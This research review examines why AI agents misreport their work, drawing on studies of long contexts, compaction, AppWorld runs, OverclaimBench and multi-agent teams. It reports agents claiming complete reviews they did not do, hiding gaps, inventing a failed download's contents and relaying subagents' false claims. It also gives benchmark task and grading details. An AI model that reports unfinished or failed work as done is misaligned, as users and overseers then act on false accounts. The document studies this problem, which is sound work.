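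To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy dropped steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning, so length was not the only problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, so length hardly affected them, but they too did worse after a history of errors.

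This gives some support to the idea that a model whose log contains "Step 3 complete" will later write "Migration complete". The support is limited because the experiment tested arithmetic, not claims about completed work. The effect also disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that these models did not refer back to their earlier answers in their reasoning. An agent writing a report usually has to refer back to its log unless it checks the database again, so reasoning may not protect it in the same way.

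Sinha and colleagues also read annotated records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks. They estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistance), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks). Some of these agents had misjudged their progress because of their own earlier output, which is close to what happens in a false report. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates depend on subjective readings.

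The evidence conflicts on whether removing old turns helps. In the running-total task, models lasted longer when they saw only the most recent turns. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found the reverse across three other step-by-step tasks and nine mostly small or old models. Each doubling of the number of operations cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and by about 50% with a shortened one. Removing old turns may have worked unusually well in the running-total task because the model needs only the latest total to continue. A final report, however, may depend on something that happened once, near the start.

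### Forgetting, misjudging and omitting

If the 40 records are missing from the report, the agent may have lost track of them, failed to see that they mattered, or left them out even though it could have reported them.

| Error | In the migration | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | The model can't produce the loader's message | Asking it to quote any errors from step 3 |
| Misjudging | It quotes the message but thinks the migration is complete | Asking it whether every record arrived |
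| Omitting | It can say that 40 records are missing, but the report does not | Comparing that answer with the report |

Chroma mostly measured whether models could find and use information, which is relevant to forgetting. Du and colleagues separated forgetting from misjudging, and Sinha and colleagues studied errors in carrying out steps. No model in these experiments did a job and then reported on it, so the experiments could not detect omissions from a report. An agent may become less accurate in a long context and still report its failures faithfully. It may also mislead its user when the context is short. Smyth and colleagues found misleading reports on their benchmark, OverclaimBench, even though every collection of files fit in the context window.

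### Search agents in 2026

The closest measurement of how agents end long runs is in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026). Xia, Wang and colleagues gave four open models difficult questions to research, with up to 100 turns of searching and reading. A judge model compared each final answer with the correct one and with the agent's last reasoning before it. Its classifications matched those of human experts in 98.7% of a sample. A run could end in four ways: the agent gave up, gave a clear answer despite doubts in its reasoning, gave a clear answer without such doubts, or ran out of turns or context before answering.

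Short runs that failed tended to end in confident wrong answers. As runs grew longer, accuracy fell sharply, and more runs ended with the agent giving up or giving a wrong answer that it had doubted in its reasoning. This happened long before the context window was full. Harder questions lead to longer runs, which could explain the pattern, but these endings were also common among failures on questions that the same model usually solved. Among runs of similar length, they were more common when the agent had made more failed attempts. Telling the agent to keep searching barely helped. For GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, it lowered the share of runs with these endings from 58.2% to 57.8%.

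Longer runs made these agents less sure of their wrong answers. That should make their reports more honest, but only if they tell the user about their doubts. In one case, the question asked for the governor of a state that met several conditions. The agent noted in its reasoning that Alaska failed two of them, but it answered only "Frank H. Murkowski". The BrowseComp figures from Xia and colleagues can be used to work out how often something like this happened among failed runs.

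| Model | Runs that failed | Gave up | Clear answer, doubts in reasoning | Clear answer, no doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 66% | 58% | 30% | 12% |
| GLM-5.0 | 55% | 34% | 47% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5 | 65% | 30% | 52% | 18% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 64% | 8% | 75% | 17% |

The last three columns are shares of the failed runs. GLM-4.7 gave a clear but wrong answer in 42% of its failed runs, and MiniMax-M2.5 did so in 92%. These percentages only approximate conditional misreporting rates, because the agents submitted their answers through a tool with a standard format, which may have discouraged caveats, and because a short answer to a question differs from a report on work. Still, the four models ended their failed runs in very different ways, although all of them worked in the same kind of single-path loop.

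### When one user saw agents oversell their work

In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, described his experience with two Anthropic models in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. Given large tasks with loose specifications, Claude Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and then claimed to have finished. This tended to happen near the end of its 200,000-token context window, though sometimes earlier. He saw a milder form of the same problem in Opus 4.6, which had a 1-million-token window, at roughly 500,000 to 700,000 tokens.

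These are one user's impressions. Greenblatt did not count cases or compare runs under controlled conditions. His work changed around the time he switched models, and he often ran agents unattended on tasks that were very hard to check. He expects less of this in ordinary programming with a person closely involved.

Greenblatt suggests that the cause may be training rather than failing memory. Opus 4.5 often finished just before it ran out of context, so it may have learned to wrap up before compaction. Some training scaffolds may have handled compaction badly or cut runs off at the limit, in which case an agent that stopped early would have scored better than one that kept going. This could explain why the agent stops, but not why its report leaves out the unfinished parts. He suspects the omissions arise because training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for skipping the difficult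 parts and not mentioning it.

Neither context length nor approaching compaction fully explains Greenblatt's observations. If overselling began at a certain number of tokens, Opus 4.6 should have started at about the same point as Opus 4.5, unless the newer model copes better with length. If it depended on the distance to the limit, Opus 4.6 should have started much closer to 1 million tokens. Greenblatt adds that his scaffold usually kept Opus 4.6 away from its limit, so he may not have seen how it behaves there. Running one model on the same tasks with different compaction limits would separate the two explanations.

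Greenblatt's observations are evidence against forgetting. When he asked an agent whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically said immediately that it had not. In another case, an agent ran a script to set up new machines, and the script failed and printed errors. The agent reported only that the job was done, but it acknowledged the failure when he asked about it later. The information was evidently still available, which suggests that the agent left it out rather than forgot it. But a direct question also prompts the model to check, and it may not have made that check while writing its report. Greenblatt is unsure how aware the model was, at that point, of what the report left out.

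### What shorter contexts repair

Agents can't keep everything in context. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), a single coding problem can take one model an average of 154 turns and 8 million tokens. Scaffolds also compact the context well before they have to. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites advice from Anthropic to do so after as few as 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work.

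Xia and colleagues tested whether this helps by comparing an agent that kept its full history with one that summarized it at 32,000 tokens and with FoldAgent, which hands parts of the search to subagents and keeps only their summaries. The results below are for Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp, per 100 runs. The figures for confident wrong answers are what remains after subtracting the other outcomes from 100.

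| Ending | Full history | Compaction | Subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 35.0 | 46.6 | 54.0 |
| Gave up, or wrong with doubts in the reasoning | 53.4 | 2.4 | 6.4 |
| Wrong without such doubts | 11.6 | 13.0 | 9.2 |
| No answer | 0.0 | 38.0 | 30.4 |

When compaction shortened the context, the agents kept searching. Many found the right answer, and many others reached the limit of 100 turns. On this benchmark, compaction made the agent more reliable but hardly changed the number of confident wrong answers. Excluding runs without an answer would give a very different impression. Confident errors made up 18% of the wrong or abandoned answers with the full history and 84% with compaction, because nearly all the other failures had become successes or runs without an answer.

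The benefit also depended on the model. For GLM-4.7, subagents did worse than compaction on BrowseComp, with 44% correct answers against 49%.

### What compaction can lose or add

Chen and colleagues examined runs that went wrong because of a bad summary. In about 90% of them, the summary had left something out. One agent had three candidates for an answer and had partly verified the right one, Tom. The summary listed only the other two, and the agent never returned to Tom. In other cases, the summary added something false. One summary changed an instruction to remove a function's calls from one file into an instruction to remove them everywhere, and the agent broke the code.

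In either case the agent has no way to notice, because its later steps follow from the summary and so look consistent. If the summary of the migration was "records loaded", asking the agent afterward about errors in step 3 would not help. This is a clearer case of forgetting than anything a long context does on its own.

The timing of compaction affects the risk. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* argues that scaffolds that summarize at fixed intervals often do so in the middle of a subtask and erase information the model still needs. Scaffolds that wait until the context is nearly full let outdated and mistaken text influence the model for many steps.

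Summaries can also turn guesses into apparent facts. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 prompts that agent systems use for compaction and found that 21 include instructions to give decisions or next steps as well as a record of events. They also analyzed 667 summaries from AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday app tasks. Only 3.4% of the entries recording exact identifiers lacked a source in the environment's output or the previous summary, compared with up to 67.7% of the entries listing open tasks.

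Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs, 29 of which failed on an action that carried out a specific summary entry. In 15 of these, the summary had changed the meaning of the user's request. In another six, it had either continued an earlier choice by the agent or presented a partial result as complete. Presenting partial results as complete matters most for reporting, but they do not count those cases separately, so there are at most six. The tasks were fairly short, with the full history peaking at about 12,500 tokens on average. Compaction lowered the share of test tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved from 84.1% with the full history to 76.8%.

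Compaction can make an agent too pessimistic. In the coding runs in *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), an agent had worried about whether a planned change was technically possible, then settled the question. The summaries did not record how, and some of the agents that continued from them came to believe that the change was impossible. Such an agent could sincerely report a blocker that does not exist. In several runs, however, a Qwen model overturned a strongly negative summary within a few dozen entries.

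*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a task may fail after compaction for unrelated reasons. To show that compaction caused a particular false report, researchers would need to continue the same run from the same point with and without the summary and compare the two reports.

Chen and colleagues built Slipstream, which does something similar while the agent works. The agent continues for a few steps with its full history while another process writes the summary. A judge then checks whether the summary contains what the agent needed in those steps. This raised accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points. Min and Chen instead delete summary entries that have no source. Their method raised the share of tasks solved in all three attempts, but it cannot restore anything the summary left out.

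Both methods are designed to help the agent finish the task, but an honest report may need different information. Slipstream gave its judge an average of 3.7 further steps on coding tasks and 2.1 on web searches. In the migration, the agent does not need the 40 rejected records to send the emails or shut down the old database. A summary that omits them could therefore pass the check, and the omission would matter only when the agent wrote its report.

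## Do planner-executor agents report failure more often than single-path agents?

In the closest direct comparison, neither design ever reported a failure. Advani reanalyzed 8,190 AppWorld runs by agents of four designs, including a single-path ReAct loop and a planner-executor agent. Together, these two reported success at the end of 2,602 runs, and roughly three quarters of those reports were probably false. Agents of the other two designs sometimes reported failure. ReAct loops and planner-executor agents may be bad at recognizing their own failures, or the ones in this study may have had no way to report them.

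### What AppWorld records

AppWorld simulates nine apps, including Amazon, Gmail, Spotify and Venmo, with accounts for about 100 fictional people. *ProST* (2025) lists 168 "normal" test tasks and 417 "challenge" tasks, which involve unfamiliar apps. In a made-up example, an agent has to find the amount of a phone bill in Gmail and request a third of it from each of two roommates on Venmo.

When the agent considers itself finished, it calls a function that writes a status, "success" or "fail", to a database. The agents in these runs wrote no closing message, so the status was their whole report. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) points out that separate tests then check the final state of the apps, including any collateral damage. The agent in the example would therefore fail if it also sent a request to a third person. When the tests fail,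 Advani counts a "success" status as a false success and a "fail" status as an honest failure.

| Design | Runs | Success | Fail | No status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| react | 2,340 | 1,503 (64%) | 0 | 837 (36%) |
| plan_exec | 2,340 | 1,099 (47%) | 0 | 1,241 (53%) |
| full_code_refl | 2,340 | 1,224 (52%) | 293 (13%) | 823 (35%) |
| ipfuncall | 1,170 | 790 (68%) | 161 (14%) | 219 (19%) |

Advani names the designs but doesn't describe them. Judging by their names, "full_code_refl" appears to write a complete program and revise it after reflecting on the result, and "ipfuncall" appears to work through function calls. If ipfuncall makes some calls, reads the results and then makes more, it is a single-path agent too. In that case, one single-path agent reported failure in 14% of its runs and another never did, so following a single path can't explain the difference.

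Even full_code_refl and ipfuncall falsely claimed success in most of their failed runs with a status (75% and 77%, respectively). Advani's two tables give slightly different counts of honest failures (293 and 161 in one, 295 and 159 in the other), but this hardly affects the rates. The rate varied much more between models than between these two designs, from 67% for Llama 3 to 89% for DeepSeek Coder. The designs also didn't use the same mix of models. Advani lists four models for ipfuncall, but its 1,170 runs are exactly enough for two models to attempt 585 tasks each.

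### Did the agents have a way to report failure?

Advani treats the "fail" reports as a sign that full_code_refl and ipfuncall can assess their own work. Advani argues that the status field is uninformative for the other two designs because they wrote "success" whenever they finished, whatever the outcome. The false-success rates therefore exclude those two designs.

The complete absence of failure reports is suspicious. If each ReAct run that wrote a status had even a 1% chance of reporting failure, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in 1,503 runs would be 0.99^1503, or about 3 in 10 million. The runs were not independent, since they came from a few models attempting the same tasks. But agents that tend to overclaim would normally still report a few failures, so the absence of any suggests that the option may have been missing. If the prompt showed only the call for a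 successful ending, or the function filled in "success" by default, that status would mean little more than that the run had finished.

Not every team's prompt asks the agent to report a status. The AppWorld prompt in *ExpHarness* (2026), for example, tells the agent to end by calling a function with an answer and does not mention a status. An agent that followed this prompt exactly would never report failure, even if it knew it had failed.

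In *Harness as a Language*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran AppWorld's own ReAct prompt with GPT-5.4 nano, a small recent model. This prompt, by contrast, did show the agent how to report failure, by calling the function with the status "fail". The agent used this option, sometimes too readily. It wrote code with conditional branches, such as one that would report failure if a search returned nothing, and sometimes reached that branch before doing any substantial work. Li, Liu and colleagues estimate that the agent failed about 1% of the tasks because of this. They left the option out of their own prompts.

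So a ReAct loop can report failure, but it is unclear whether the agents in Advani's data had the same instructions. If they did, they never used the option in 1,503 runs, and the newer model's use of it would point to a difference between models. Otherwise, the zeros are not evidence about honesty. The same question applies to plan_exec. Until someone checks the original prompts and code, the zeros are poor evidence about either design.

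The 1% figure also shows why a developer might leave the option out. On a benchmark that scores only completed work, an agent gains nothing by admitting failure and loses points if it gives up too early. For a user, though, an occasional unnecessary "fail" may be acceptable if the agent also reports the real ones.

### Estimating the missing rates

Advani gives no false-success counts for react and plan_exec, but public scores make an estimate possible. Two leaderboards, *AppWorld Normal* and *AppWorld Challenge*, each list 14 combinations of an agent and a model. Fourteen combinations times 585 tasks is 8,190 runs, exactly Advani's total, and the four model families also match, so the public scores probably come from the same runs.

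The scores add up to 1,277 passed runs. In Advani's data, full_code_refl and ipfuncall reported success 2,014 times; 1,425 of those reports were false and 589 were true. The other two designs therefore had at most 1,277 − 589 = 688 passes. They reported success 2,602 times, so at least 2,602 − 688 = 1,914 of those reports, or 74%, were false. For full_code_refl and ipfuncall together, the figure is 71%, so success reports from the two pairs were about equally unreliable.

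The best results for each model on each test set add up to 452 passes and the worst add up to 249, so the totals for react and plan_exec must each fall between those numbers. The table assumes that every run that passed also reported success.

| Design | Claimed success, of failed runs with a status | Claimed success, of all failed runs | False successes, of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| react | 100% | 56–60% | 45–54% |
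| plan_exec | 100% | 34–41% | 28–36% |
| full_code_refl | 75% | 44% | 37% |
| ipfuncall | 77% | 59% | 47% |

The first column uses Advani's method, which excludes runs without a status. By that measure, plan_exec is no more honest than react. The second column is the conditional misreporting rate with those runs included, and the third is the overall misreporting rate. By both of these measures, plan_exec misled its user less often than react and the two designs that sometimes admitted failure.

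This advantage comes entirely from runs that stopped without writing any status, which made up more than half of plan_exec runs and about a third of react runs. A planner-executor agent might stop this way more often because it uses up its budget on planning, or because its plan ends before the call that reports the status, but the counts don't show which. Ipfuncall rarely stopped without a status, so although it admitted failure in 14% of its runs, it misreported about as large a share of all its failures as react did.

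Whether silence is better than a false "success" depends on what the scaffold does with it. In the migration from the earlier section, a user who gets no report would probably check the new database before relying on it. But if another program waits for the agent to stop and then shuts down the old database, silence would do as much damage as a false claim. The scaffold could prevent this by labeling every run without a status "stopped before finishing". If the assumption behind the table holds, this label would have been correct every time. 53% of plan_exec runs and 36% of react runs would then have an admitted failure, without any change in what the models wrote.

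### What counts as a failed run

Some of the runs counted as false successes may have reported the work accurately. Some AppWorld tasks require an answer and others only an action, and an agent automatically fails an action-only task if it submits an answer. When Li, Liu and colleagues ran the official ReAct prompt, the agent completed the action but then submitted a report about it in 14.9% of tasks. It failed about 52% of all tasks, so this mistake accounted for more than a quarter of its failures. With a clearer prompt, the agent made the mistake in only 1 of 1,251 runs.

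If one of these agents also wrote "success", Advani's method would count it as a false success, even though the roommates had received the right Venmo requests. The older models may have made this mistake more or less often, so we can't subtract it from Advani's rates, but the 75% and 77% could overstate how often agents claimed to have done work they hadn't done. The estimates for react and plan_exec have the same weakness.

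Formatting mistakes are unlikely to explain most of the false successes, though. Advani found that false successes typically followed a series of calls that only read data, such as repeated requests for a list of Venmo transactions. Honest failures more often followed repeated attempts to change something, such as placing the same Amazon order two or three times. This may mean that agents admit failure when an app keeps rejecting their calls, but miss it when every call works and the result is wrong.

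The rates for different apps fit this reading. False successes made up 94.5% of the failures with a status on Spotify tasks and 91.9% on SimpleNote tasks, which mostly involve reading, but 65.2% on Amazon tasks, where the agent has to place orders or make payments. They were also more common on easy tasks (88.2%) than on the hardest ones (70.1%). On easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made an average of 23 calls, while those that admitted failure had made 37. False claims there tended to come from agents that stopped early, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents overclaim because they have put in so much effort. On the hardest tasks, agents made an average of 51 calls before a false claim and 34 before an admission, so effort could still play some part there.

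These results all come from old models. The strongest, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, passed at most 30.2% of the challenge tasks, while GPT-5.4 nano passed 67.5% of them with the clearer prompt. Newer models fail less often, and their remaining failures may differ in kind, so the rates and the ranking of the designs may not apply to current agents.

### Agents that could report failure and didn't

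A small test with a browser agent avoids the problem of the missing option. One developer had two models attempt four tasks on web pages, such as logging in or deleting items until one was left, 20 times each. A program checked the page against a condition that the agent never saw. In 91 of the 160 runs, the agent reported success when it had failed, and in none did it correctly report a failure.

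These agents could report failure. In a separate set of login runs, the developer ended the session halfway through by clearing the cookies and reloading the page. In 18 of 20 runs, Mistral Small, one of the two models, reported that the login page had returned. It seems to have reported failure when it was obvious but not when it was subtle, much like the agents on AppWorld.

This is weak evidence. The developer wrote the software, ran the test and checked the results, nobody else repeated the work, and the developer had already found five measurement errors in the software. The tasks were few and simple. The test also had no planner-executor agent, so it can't show that a single path was the cause. It does show that an agent that can report failure may still almost never do so, so adding a "fail" status to react and plan_exec might not have changed much.

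An obvious failure doesn't guarantee an honest report either. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents whose download tool doesn't work. An agent may invent the file's contents, save them under the expected name and tell the user that the download succeeded. The study uses 200 simple reading, writing and searching tasks with constraints like this, but does not compare agent designs.

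### Does a written plan help?

A planner-executor agent does have one possible advantage for honest reporting, which the AppWorld data can't show. A program can compare the agent's plan with what it did. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) uses a check that matches the steps of a declared plan to the agent's actions and passes a run only if every step it can score appears in the right order. A scaffold could attach the result to the final report, so that a user would learn about a skipped step even if the model's report omitted it.

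The check measures whether an agent followed its plan, not whether it reported honestly. An agent can depart from a bad plan and say so, or follow a plan exactly and still fail. In the migration, the agent ran the loader in step 3 as planned, so the check would pass even though 40 records were missing. To catch the missing records, the plan would have to include the expected result of 1,000 records in the new database, and something other than the agent would have to count them.

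## Does dividing work among subagents make the final report more honest?

In the most direct experiment so far, agents that had to use subagents misled their users less often than agents that had to work alone, largely because they finished more of the work. When the agents with subagents left work unfinished, they almost never admitted it. Smyth and colleagues ran this experiment with OverclaimBench, their set of file-review tasks. They also did a larger set of runs in which agents could choose whether to delegate.

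### What OverclaimBench counts as misleading

In each task, an agent must review a collection of files and write a one-page brief. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, such as a disabled fraud alarm or an incorrect proof step.

| Task | Files to review | Input tokens | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 17,381 | 4 |
| Review of an infrastructure configuration | 100 | 53,616 | 1 |
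| Release check on a payments service | 221 | 99,792 | 4 |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 380,878 | 3 |
| Planning a software team's next sprint | 519 | 133,374 | 3 |

The tasks were long but feasible. No tools were broken, no files were missing, and the prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped their reviews. Even the proof collection took up only 76% of the smallest context window among the eight commercial models, so a lack of room can't explain why those models skipped files. The study also included four open-weight models (models that anyone can download), and Smyth and colleagues could not rule out that context limits affected them.

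A file counted as touched if at least one line unique to it reached the agent's context, whether the agent opened the file, searched it or printed it along with many others. Seeing only the filename did not count. Files read by subagents counted too.

A run counts as complete if it touched every file, which is a generous rule. In one such run, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that it had read all 240 proofs, although only 57% of the lines had reached its context. Among all complete runs, 17.8% read less than half of the lines, so some of their reports probably overstate the work as well.

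If a run missed at least one file, Claude Opus 4.8 acted as a judge. It received the agent's report and the lists of touched and untouched files, and it chose one of three labels:

- **Explicit overclaim.** Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full.
- **Omission.** GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. This was true, but compiling a file doesn't show its text to the model, and the agent never read anything from 85 of them.
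- **Admission.** Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and called a group of 113 unread proofs the main gap in its review.

Explicit overclaims and omissions both count as misleading. To test the judge, Smyth and colleagues had it classify every incomplete run eight times. It gave the same label all eight times for 91% of these runs, and most disagreements were between the two misleading labels.

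### Results when agents could choose

Eleven of the twelve models did 100 runs each. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews and did only 40 runs, which brought the total for all twelve models to 1,140.

| Result | Runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Admitted a gap | 152 | 13.3% |
| Left a gap undisclosed | 213 | 18.7% |
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

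The agents left 67.9% of the reviews incomplete and gave misleading reports on 80.4% of the incomplete ones. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

False claims of a complete review often hid defects. Agents that made them missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their readers knew that the review was partial.

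These rates don't describe ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and spread the evidence across many files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

Some agents used subagents without being told to, including Claude Sonnet 5 in 61 of its 100 runs and Claude Fable 5 in 44. Across both models, 41% of the runs with subagents were incomplete, compared with 89% of the runs without them. Among incomplete runs, explicit overclaims were also less common when the agent had used subagents (56% compared with 74%). But the agents delegated more on some tasks than on others, so the tasks could account for much of the difference.

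### Results when agents had to delegate

To remove that choice, Smyth and colleagues ran six models on the same five tasks under two conditions, with 20 runs per combination, or 1,200 runs in all. They told half of the agents to "use subagents to carry out substantive portions of the work" and to synthesize the findings themselves. They told the other half not to use subagents and to "carry out and synthesize all of the work yourself", and every agent in both groups complied.

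Delegating to subagents improved the reviews. The average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, the share of lines read from 67.0% to 87.3%, and the share of planted defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. All six models improved on all three measures.

Smyth and colleagues give the reporting results mostly as percentages. Converted to counts, they look like this:

| Per 600 runs | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
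|---|---|---|
| Complete reviews | 258 | 405 |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Gap admitted | 66 | 12 |
| Gap left undisclosed | 69 | 85 |
| Complete review falsely claimed | 207 | 98 |
| All misleading reports | 276 | 183 |
| Conditional misreporting rate | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Overall misreporting rate | 46.0% | 30.5% |

The overall and conditional misreporting rates moved in opposite directions, as in the invented example of designs A and B in the first section. A user who reads one of these reports and sees no gap mentioned is less likely to be misled if the agent delegated. Assuming every complete review was presented as complete, 52% of the reports that admitted no gap were misleading when subagents were forbidden (276 of 534), compared with 31% when they were required (183 of 588).

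Someone who relies on the agent to point out its own gaps is worse off when it uses subagents. The agents admitted about one gap in five without subagents, but only about one in sixteen with them.

### Claude and GPT models

Nearly all the lost admissions came from the Claude models, because the GPT models had made very few to begin with.

| Per 300 runs | Claude, alone | Claude, subagents | GPT, alone | GPT, subagents |
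|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reviews | 159 | 85 | 183 | 110 |
| Gap admitted | 56 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Misleading reports | 103 | 75 | 173 | 108 |
| Conditional misreporting rate | 65% | 88% | 95% | 98% |

The Claude models' conditional rate rose by more than chance would plausibly explain. The GPT models' rate was already so high that it could hardly have risen, and delegation did not significantly lower it for any of the three.

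Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5 left only six reviews incomplete with subagents, so the share of those with misleading reports means little. Claude Fable 5 admitted 20 gaps when it worked alone and none when it delegated. GPT-5.6 Terra gained the least from subagents, with 64 incomplete reviews instead of 75, and all 64 reports were misleading. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model to produce more misleading reports with subagents (48 instead of 45), even though it left fewer reviews incomplete. That difference of three runs in a hundred could easily be chance.

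### Did delegation change the reporting or only the failures?

Smyth and colleagues assigned the two conditions, so the drop from 276 to 183 misleading reports is a fair estimate of the effect of the instruction to delegate. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, but this rise is harder to interpret because the 342 reviews that agents failed to complete alone may involve different kinds of failure from the 195 that they failed to complete even with help.

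If delegation only completed some reviews and did not change how agents reported the rest, then to produce the observed counts it would have had to complete 54 of the 66 reviews whose gaps agents would otherwise have admitted (82%), but only 93 of the 276 they would otherwise have misreported (34%). This is possible, because an agent that knows it stopped after 74 of 240 proofs can give the rest to subagents, while an agent that wrongly believes it has covered everything has no reason to assign more work.

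The mix of tasks could have a similar effect. When agents could choose whether to delegate, admissions were more common in the proof review than in the other tasks. If subagents completed many of the proof reviews, the number of admissions would drop without any agent becoming less candid. The published tests don't adjust for this because they pool the five tasks.

Claude Opus 5 used no subagents in either set of runs, so delegation can't explain why its conditional rate rose. In the first set, it left 61 of 100 reviews incomplete and misreported 59% of those. In the later set, which forbade subagents, it left only 28 incomplete and misreported 75% of those. The increase in the rate could be chance, since it rests on only 28 reviews, but the drop in incomplete reviews is far too large to be chance.

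That drop also suggests that the instruction to do "all of the work" made agents in the no-subagent condition more thorough than ordinary single-path agents. The three GPT models, which never delegated by choice either, also left fewer reviews incomplete when given the instruction (183 of 300, down from 219). The experiment might therefore have shown a larger reduction in misleading reports from delegation if it had compared delegating agents with agents that had no such instruction.

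A change in the set of incomplete reviews can't explain everything, though. When Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 worked alone, their reports on all 131 incomplete reviews either admitted the gap or falsely claimed a complete review. With subagents, 18 of their 79 reports on incomplete reviews did neither and left the gap undisclosed. Delegation could not have added this third type of report just by turning incomplete reviews into complete ones, so it seems to have changed the reporting too, at least for these two models.

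One possible reason is that the parent agent no longer has a record of what is missing. If six subagents each return a list of findings, the parent can describe those findings without claiming that the subagents read every file, and it may have no list of unread files to disclose. To test this, researchers could leave the same files unread in both conditions and compare how the agents report those files.

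### When a false claim starts with a subagent

A parent agent can repeat a subagent's false claim in good faith, because it normally doesn't see the tool calls behind the subagent's final message. A gap in the work may be missing from the final report because the subagent didn't mention it or because the parent left it out. OverclaimBench adds together the files read by the parent and its subagents, so its totals don't show which of these happened. The scaffold also saved the subagents' sessions, and comparing their final messages with the parent's report would show where the gap was omitted.

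Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, may relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them, according to a review in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model with access to internal discussions, reviewed the draft safety assessment and cited internal reports and preliminary measurements as evidence of this behavior. It also recommended acknowledging the limited testing of multi-agent settings as a weakness of the assessment.

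Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and said it planned to include such settings in the future. It didn't publish how often the behavior occurs, so it could be common or rare. The same assessment reports a substantial improvement in how often Opus 5 discloses its own bad or lazy work. An agent could improve in that respect and still repeat a subagent's false claim, because it can disclose its own shortcuts without checking for the subagent's.

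A parent agent doesn't always simply repeat its subagents' reports. In one OverclaimBench run, Fable 5 divided the 221 files of the payments service among six subagents, which together read every line. The parent then reported that it had checked every serious finding against the source, and its report included all four planted defects. However, a parent could confirm every defect that its subagents reported and still not notice that one of them had skipped 30 files.

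### A research team that reported success too early

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe how false claims moved through a longer chain of agents. They built a pipeline of six agents to carry out machine-learning research. The agents proposed an idea, turned it into hypotheses, planned the experiments, evaluated the output, revised the project if necessary and outlined a paper. Claude Code wrote the code, ran the experiments and later turned the outline into a full paper. The agents shared a folder, so each could read what the others had written.

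Three of the four projects failed. The fourth produced a paper that a conference for AI-written research accepted. The agents repeatedly reported success after experiments had clearly failed, and they exaggerated the importance of their results.

During one project's experiments with a new way to train a world model, a program that learns to predict its surroundings, an agent announced that the hypothesis was "successfully validated" because the new method matched the baseline, the existing method used for comparison. But the code had been sending the program zeros instead of actual rewards, so part of it had nothing to learn from. The baseline also scored 95% below its published results, so matching it was almost no evidence that the new method worked.

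Trehan and Chopra traced the false reports of success to the files that agents used for evaluation. The agents relied on reports written while the experiments were running instead of examining the raw logs, so an optimistic summary could become the evidence for the next one.

The agent that evaluated the output caught some of these problems. It rated the world-model experiment's fidelity to the plan as "Low" and concluded that the setup was broken. In another failed project, it noted that Claude Code had replaced the proposed algorithm with a simpler one and that the test was so easy that both methods scored perfectly. But in the project that led to the accepted paper, no agent flagged the degenerate output until a person stepped in. The first draft of that paper also played down the study's limitations.

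So the extra agents repeated false claims but also corrected some. Trehan and Chopra acknowledge that four projects are too few to show how common either was. They also didn't run a single agent on the same projects, so the case study can't show whether dividing the work made the reports worse. Claude Code ran the experiments in its own long sessions, and at least some of the false claims of success started there, before any other agent was involved.

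### When no agent checks the whole job

People in a group may fail to act on a problem because each of them leaves it to someone else, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found something similar in teams of Claude models. They compared a single coding agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided a program into eight parts, one for each coder.

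In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Programs built by teams generally caught fewer cases than those built by single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 or less for the two weakest models.

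Another Claude model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent tested the whole program on real data, whether any noticed that it was missing patients, and whether any tried to fix the problem. Teams of Mythos Preview did each of these less often than the single agent. When an agent in a team did notice the problem, it sometimes said that another agent should fix it or argued that it didn't need fixing. The annotation instructions also describe a "silent passthrough", in which an agent "saw the harm, said nothing, signed off".

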